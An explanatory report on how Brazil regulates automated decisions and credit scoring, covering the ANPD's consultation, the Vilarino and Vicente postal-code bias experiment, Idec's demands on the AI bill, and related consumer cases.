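Responses to the ANPD's consultation suggest there is room for such a compromise. Respondents generally agreed that people should be able to understand the reasoning behind a decision well enough to challenge it, but not necessarily its technical workings. They disagreed about how much detail this requires. Some thought it was enough to disclose the data and the purpose of the processing, and some considered the method itself secret. Others suggested audits to check whether a company's claim of secrecy was justified.

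Idec also favours audits, partly because individual explanations cannot reveal harm to a whole group. It wanted the authorities to examine high-risk systems regularly, without waiting for a complaint, and to have access to the algorithms and the data. An auditor could then check the weights without publishing them. But Article 20 lets the ANPD audit only after a company has refused an explanation on grounds of secrecy. Cardoso warned in 2020 that even these audits would require highly specialised staff, whom the new authority did not yet have.

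### The ANPD's consultation

The ANPD has since begun work on rules for article 20, as part of an artificial intelligence project on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. It invited contributions from 6 November 2024 to 24 January 2025 and received 124. Half came from individuals, 25% from private companies, 22% from non-profit organisations and 3% from public institutions. The ANPD summarised the arguments in Technical Note 12/2025, which is not a draft rule, but did not report how many respondents held each view. Some respondents asked the ANPD to keep their contributions confidential because they contained trade secrets.

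Most of the disagreement was about whether companies have to provide human review. Respondents agreed that it was good practice, and many thought it necessary for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Some gave the refusal of credit as an example. Opponents cited the cost and argued that the legislature had deliberately removed the requirement, so the ANPD had no basis for bringing it back.

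That argument is strong against a general duty of human review, because an authority cannot easily restore by regulation what Congress chose to leave out, but it is weaker against rules on the quality of a review. The ANPD could still require a company to consider the person's arguments, give reasons and answer by a deadline, whether a human or a program conducts the review. Respondents proposed several such conditions, including an impartial reviewer with access to all the relevant information. They also suggested that the ANPD treat voluntary human review as a mitigating factor when it penalises a company.

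Another dispute, over whether article 20 should also cover intermediate decisions that influence a later one, may matter more for credit scoring. Two respondents said it should. Others replied that an intermediate decision has no effect on anyone, and one respondent argued that a decision which only feeds into a wider assessment is not an automated decision. A bureau could make the same argument about its scores. If the ANPD agreed, the man with the score of 430 could ask the phone company to review its refusal, but article 20 would not oblige the bureau to review his score.

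## Discrimination in credit scores and other consumer algorithms

If the man with the score of 430 got the data, the weights and the human reviewer that Idec wants for him, he would learn why he has that score, but not whether people from his part of the country, or of his colour, score lower than others who pay just as reliably. Finding that out requires comparing thousands of files, and Idec relies on an experiment that did so.

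### The postal-code experiment

Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, built a scoring model from the records of 98,698 real people. Each record had ten features, covering age, credit and financial history, payment habits and the first three digits of the person's postal code, which mark an area larger than a neighbourhood and smaller than a state. The model predicted whether the person would default within a year, meaning fall more than 90 days behind on a payment of over R$100. About a third of the people in the data defaulted.

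Vilarino and Vicente trained the model on 72,271 records from 2017 and tested it on 26,427 from early 2018. They used boosted decision trees, a method that builds small trees of yes-or-no questions one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Their model had 250 trees, each at most three questions deep.

The model had an AUC of 0.74 on the test records. This means that if one person who defaulted and one who did not were picked at random, the model would give the defaulter the higher risk about 74% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

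A model like this has no fixed number of points for each factor. To find out what the postal code was doing, Vilarino and Vicente used SHAP values, a technique inspired by game theory that divides a single prediction among the features behind it. The contribution of feature *i* to the prediction for a person *x* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

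Here *N* is the set of all features, and *f(x_S)* is the average prediction given only the values of the features in *S*. For every set without feature *i*, the formula calculates how much the prediction changes when *i* is added, then averages these changes so that each set size counts equally.

Two features are enough to show how it works. Imagine that the model predicts a default risk of 0.34 when it knows nothing about a person, 0.40 when it knows only the postal code, 0.20 when it knows only the payment history, and 0.24 when it knows both. Then

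$$\phi_{\text{postal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.40 - 0.34) + (0.24 - 0.20)\right] = +0.05$$

$$\phi_{\text{payment}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.20 - 0.34) + (0.24 - 0.40)\right] = -0.15$$

The contributions add up to the whole difference, since 0.34 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.24. This person's payment record lowers the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, and their address raises it by 5.

### What the postal code was measuring

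Vilarino and Vicente found an 83% correlation between the postal code's average contribution in each area and the share of residents who had not declared themselves white in the 2010 census. The average predicted risk of default had only a 48% correlation with that share, so an auditor who looked only at the final predictions could easily have missed the connection.

But lenders act on the final prediction, so the 48% is closer to what borrowers experience. Neither figure shows how many points anyone loses, because a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how large the effect is.

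Vilarino and Vicente then replaced the postal codes of people in São Paulo state with a postal code from Bahia, changing nothing else. The share of people who declare themselves non-white is 36% in São Paulo and 78% in Bahia. The score fell in 99.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the change lowers scores, but it doesn't show by how much, since the count includes even the smallest drop.

In their most revealing test, they replaced the postal code in the model with the racial composition of the area. The new model's accuracy and rates of each kind of error were practically identical to the old model's. The larger the non-white share of an area, the higher the risk the model assigned to its residents.

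The experiment cannot separate the effect of race from that of poverty, because Vilarino and Vicente did not run the same test with an area's average income, which might have replaced the postal code just as well. They acknowledge that the two models could match for other reasons. The distinction matters less in law than it might seem, because indirect discrimination depends on who is disadvantaged, whatever the model was picking up.

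Vilarino and Vicente also compared errors across Brazil's five regions. People who would have paid were more likely to be wrongly marked as defaulters in the North, Northeast and Centre-West than in the whiter South and Southeast. This result is harder to interpret, because even a well-calibrated model will usually make more of these mistakes in a region where people default more often. The two researchers warn against reading too much into it.

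### Was it Serasa's algorithm?

In its 2024 submission to the Senate, Idec used the 83% figure to argue that apparently neutral data can harm a vulnerable group. It cited Serasa Experian's algorithms as an example and described them as the first publicly documented case of algorithmic racism in Brazilian credit.

That overstates the evidence. Vilarino and Vicente's 2020 paper describes an experimental model and does not say that Serasa or anyone else ever used it to score customers. Vicente worked at Experian DataLabs, a research arm of the group that owns Serasa, and the lab supported the study. Idec cites a later chapter by Vilarino in *O consumidor na era da pontuação de crédito*, a 2022 book on credit scoring edited by Idec researcher Juliana Oms. In the paper, Vilarino and Vicente claimed more narrowly that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first documented case of racial bias in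 a machine-learning credit score built with Brazilian data.

Vilarino and Vicente chose features almost entirely by how much they improved the prediction, which they describe as standard practice among developers. The postal code was among the most important features. A credit bureau that works the same way will probably get a similar result unless it checks for this. In 2019, Idec asked ANBC for the data behind the score, partly to find out whether any bureau uses postal codes this way.

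### Judging people by their group

Bianca Kremer, who wrote the same book's chapter on gender and race, argues that using credit analysis in hiring is incompatible with basic ethical and legal standards and feeds "statistical discrimination", which means judging individuals by the characteristics of their group. Idec quoted Kremer to the Senate to support its case against credit scores in general, which extends the argument from jobs to loans.

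The argument would rule out all credit scoring if it were applied to lending without limit, because even a score based only on payment history places people in a group. A more defensible version would distinguish between groups that people join by their own conduct and groups they belong to because of where they live or who they are, since a borrower can start paying on time but can't reasonably be expected to move to a state with a larger share of white residents.

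The main argument for letting lenders use any data that predict default is that otherwise safer borrowers pay for other people's defaults. Consider a lender with no other costs that recovers nothing from defaulters. To break even on borrowers with a default rate *p*, it must charge interest of *p*/(1 − *p*). If 10% of borrowers default in one area and 20% in another, the rates are 11.1% and 25%. If the lender may not consider the area and lends the same amount in each, everyone pays 17.6%. Careful borrowers in the safer area then pay 6.5 percentage points more, and some of them may be poor too. The lender might also refuse more people or use a cruder substitute for the postal code.

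This serious argument ignores the careful borrower in the riskier area, who pays 25% because of the neighbours. The higher rate may itself make repayment harder. Vilarino and Vicente point out that a system for allocating credit can change people's chances of showing that they deserve it. Someone who never gets a loan at a reasonable price never builds the record that would improve their score.

The case for using the postal code also depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose without it. Vilarino and Vicente do not report how their model performs without the postal code. Lenders would have little reason to keep it if the AUC fell only from 0.74 to 0.73, but much more reason if it fell to 0.65.

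### Idec's demands on the AI bill

Brazilian law already bans information on ethnic origin from credit scores, but it does not list postal codes as sensitive data. In May 2024, Idec therefore sent comments on Bill 2338 of 2023, the main proposal for a Brazilian law on artificial intelligence, to the Senate committee that was rewriting the bill. Three of Idec's demands would affect credit most.

Idec asked the committee to name credit scoring as a high-risk use. The original bill, which came out of the work of the commission of jurists that Idec had written to in 2022, had listed creditworthiness assessments as high-risk, but the committee's draft left them out. In the same month, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its allies also asked the committee to restore part of the original list.

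High-risk status would require companies to look for problems before customers complained, whereas the ANPD can carry out audits under article 20 only after a company has refused someone an explanation. In its 2022 letter, Idec said that an impact report should at least describe the system and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to consumers and explain how the company will reduce them.

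A bureau that wanted to comply may not hold data on race, in which case it could not directly compare the scores of black and white customers. Vilarino and Vicente's experiment suggests a way round this, because they did not know anyone's race and used census figures for each area instead. A regulator could already require this method, although it is rough and would miss discrimination between neighbours.

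Idec next demanded the restoration of the original article 12, which banned systems that could cause direct or indirect discrimination, even when the criteria looked neutral. The ban included discrimination through a disproportionate impact linked to race, geographic origin, age or socioeconomic class. According to Idec, the committee had replaced the article with only a timid mention of the subject.

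Almost any credit score would fall under article 12 at first sight, since poorer people tend to score lower. However, an exception at the end of the article allows companies to treat people differently for demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate reasons. Predicting default should not be enough on its own to meet this exception, though a bureau would say it is. In the experiment, the racial composition of an area predicted default as well as the postal code did. If accuracy justified using the postal code, it would also justify using race data openly, which few people would defend. The bureau should at least have to show that it could not get nearly the same accuracy from data about the person's own conduct.

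Idec also wanted strict liability for harm caused by any AI system. The committee's draft applied it only to systems of high or excessive risk and presumed fault in other cases unless the company proved otherwise. Idec argued that this reversal of the burden of proof was not enough, because even courts struggle to understand these systems.

Strict liability would change less for credit than it seems, because the Consumer Code already imposes it in consumer cases, as Idec itself says, and the STJ's 2014 ruling allows it when a score oversteps the legal limits. Joint liability is the more useful part of the demand. Under the draft, each company would be liable only for its share of the harm from high-risk systems, so a rejected customer would have to work out how much of the harm the bureau and the lender each caused. With joint liability, the customer could claim the full amount from either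 one.

### What the Senate passed

By the time the Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, Idec had regained some of the protections against discrimination it wanted. The approved text defines indirect discrimination and gives people a right not to suffer discrimination, even from systems outside the high-risk category, according to a March 2026 technical note by CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society representatives that steers Brazil's internet policy. These provisions are less detailed than the old article 12, but a consumer could still use them to challenge the use of a postal code.

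Idec seems to have lost on credit scoring itself. The approved list of high-risk uses does not appear to include it, although a regulator might treat a loan as an essential private service, which the bill covers. The Senate dropped the committee's two levels of liability and left consumer cases to the Consumer Code. This gives borrowers, but not everyone else, most of what Idec wanted on liability.

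Regulators may add uses to the list, and CGI.br wants them to keep that power, with public participation and an analysis of the impact. Idec could therefore try again after the bill becomes law.

The bill also says that a company "may" assess the risk of its system before putting it on the market, a weakness that could matter as much as the list. A credit bureau could skip the assessment and not discover that its score belongs in a stricter category. CGI.br finds it contradictory to base a law on risk and then make the assessment optional. It proposes changing the word to "must", with a simpler procedure for small companies. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) made the same request, adding that the duty would not hold back innovation because the bill exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

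### Who should regulate credit

Brasil de Fato reported that, under the bill, existing sector regulators would keep the main role, and a new national system coordinated by the ANPD would have full powers only where no such regulator exists. According to a summary by Senado Federal, one Senate amendment would have gone further by letting each sector's authority decide which systems are high-risk after its own impact analysis.

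Banks and bureaus can make a good case for this arrangement. The Central Bank already authorises the bureaus, and it has the loan records needed to check how a change in scoring affects interest rates, as it did in 2021. A general AI authority would first have to learn the credit business, and its rules might overlap with those on banking and the positive registry. Defining AI is also a problem, because a traditional points table and a set of boosted trees can do the same job with the same postal code, and it would be odd if only the boosted trees had to pass a discrimination test.

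The case for supervision by the Central Bank has limits. Its 2021 evaluation measured interest rates and did not examine race, and in 2019 it recommended vetoing human review. The Bank is naturally more concerned with the supply of credit than with how lenders distribute it. It also does not supervise everyone who uses a score. The man with the score of 430 wanted a phone plan, so his complaint would involve the telecommunications regulator as well as the authority responsible for the bureau. A sensible compromise would be to leave supervision with the Central Bank but have Congress classify credit scoring as high-risk, so that the duty to test for discrimination would not depend on the regulator's priorities.

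Congress has not decided on the AI bill. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill together with 37 related proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Ribeiro does not appear to have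 published a replacement text, so the Senate's version is still the one under debate.

A separate bill may give Idec another route. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved the bill, which covers the rights of consumers who deal with AI. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it includes audits against algorithmic discrimination and human review of automated decisions, which Idec failed to get restored in 2019.

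### Metro cameras, a dating app and pharmacies

Idec has made similar demands of companies outside the credit industry, and it won its clearest victory against one of them, ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. Idec sued the company in 2018 over cameras attached to advertising screens. The system analysed passengers' faces to target the advertisements, and ViaQuatro had neither told passengers about it nor obtained their consent.

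The system also sorted passengers into men and women. Idec told the jurists in 2022 that this could produce wrong and discriminatory results for trans and non-binary people, since a machine assigned them a gender. In May 2021, a court ordered ViaQuatro to pay R$100,000 in collective moral damages, which the state appeals court raised to R$500,000 in 2023. The release Idec cites describes the 2021 ruling as a decision on facial recognition without consent, so the case is a weaker precedent on discrimination than on consent.

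Idec accepts credit scoring under strict rules, but it wants a complete ban on remote facial recognition and on systems that guess people's gender, age or emotions, because it believes no safeguard can contain the risk. Under the Senate's bill, the rules depend more on how a system is used. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which counts as low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when the authorities use it for mass surveillance. An advertising screen in a metro station falls somewhere between these two uses.

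Research by Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation, supported by Idec, found that the dating app Tinder charged people in several countries different prices for its paid plan, Tinder Plus, mainly according to their age. Idec called this pricing hidden and discriminatory and argued that the Consumer Code requires clear and objective criteria.

The objection to hidden pricing is the easier half of that complaint to defend. Cinemas charge students and pensioners less, and few people object, because the discount is advertised. It is less clear whether Idec would accept age-based prices that were openly advertised. In its 2022 letter, Idec accepts distinctions that are reasonable, made in good faith and logically connected to their effect. The characteristics it rules out include gender and race but not age, which the original article 12 did mention. Credit scores also vary with age,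 and older people generally got better scores in the postal-code experiment. But age helps to predict repayment in credit scoring, whereas a dating app that charges by age is probably estimating how much each customer is willing to pay.

Idec does not know whether pharmacy chains use an algorithm. The chains ask customers for their taxpayer number, and some have asked for biometric data. A pharmacy does not need the number to sell a box of tablets, and a list of someone's purchases can reveal diabetes, depression or a pregnancy. Idec took the matter to Senacon, the federal consumer secretariat, which opened an investigation in 2021. Idec said in its 2022 letter that nobody had confirmed whether the chains used artificial intelligence, for example to set the discounts customers get for giving their number. Customers who pay more than others have no way of finding out why.
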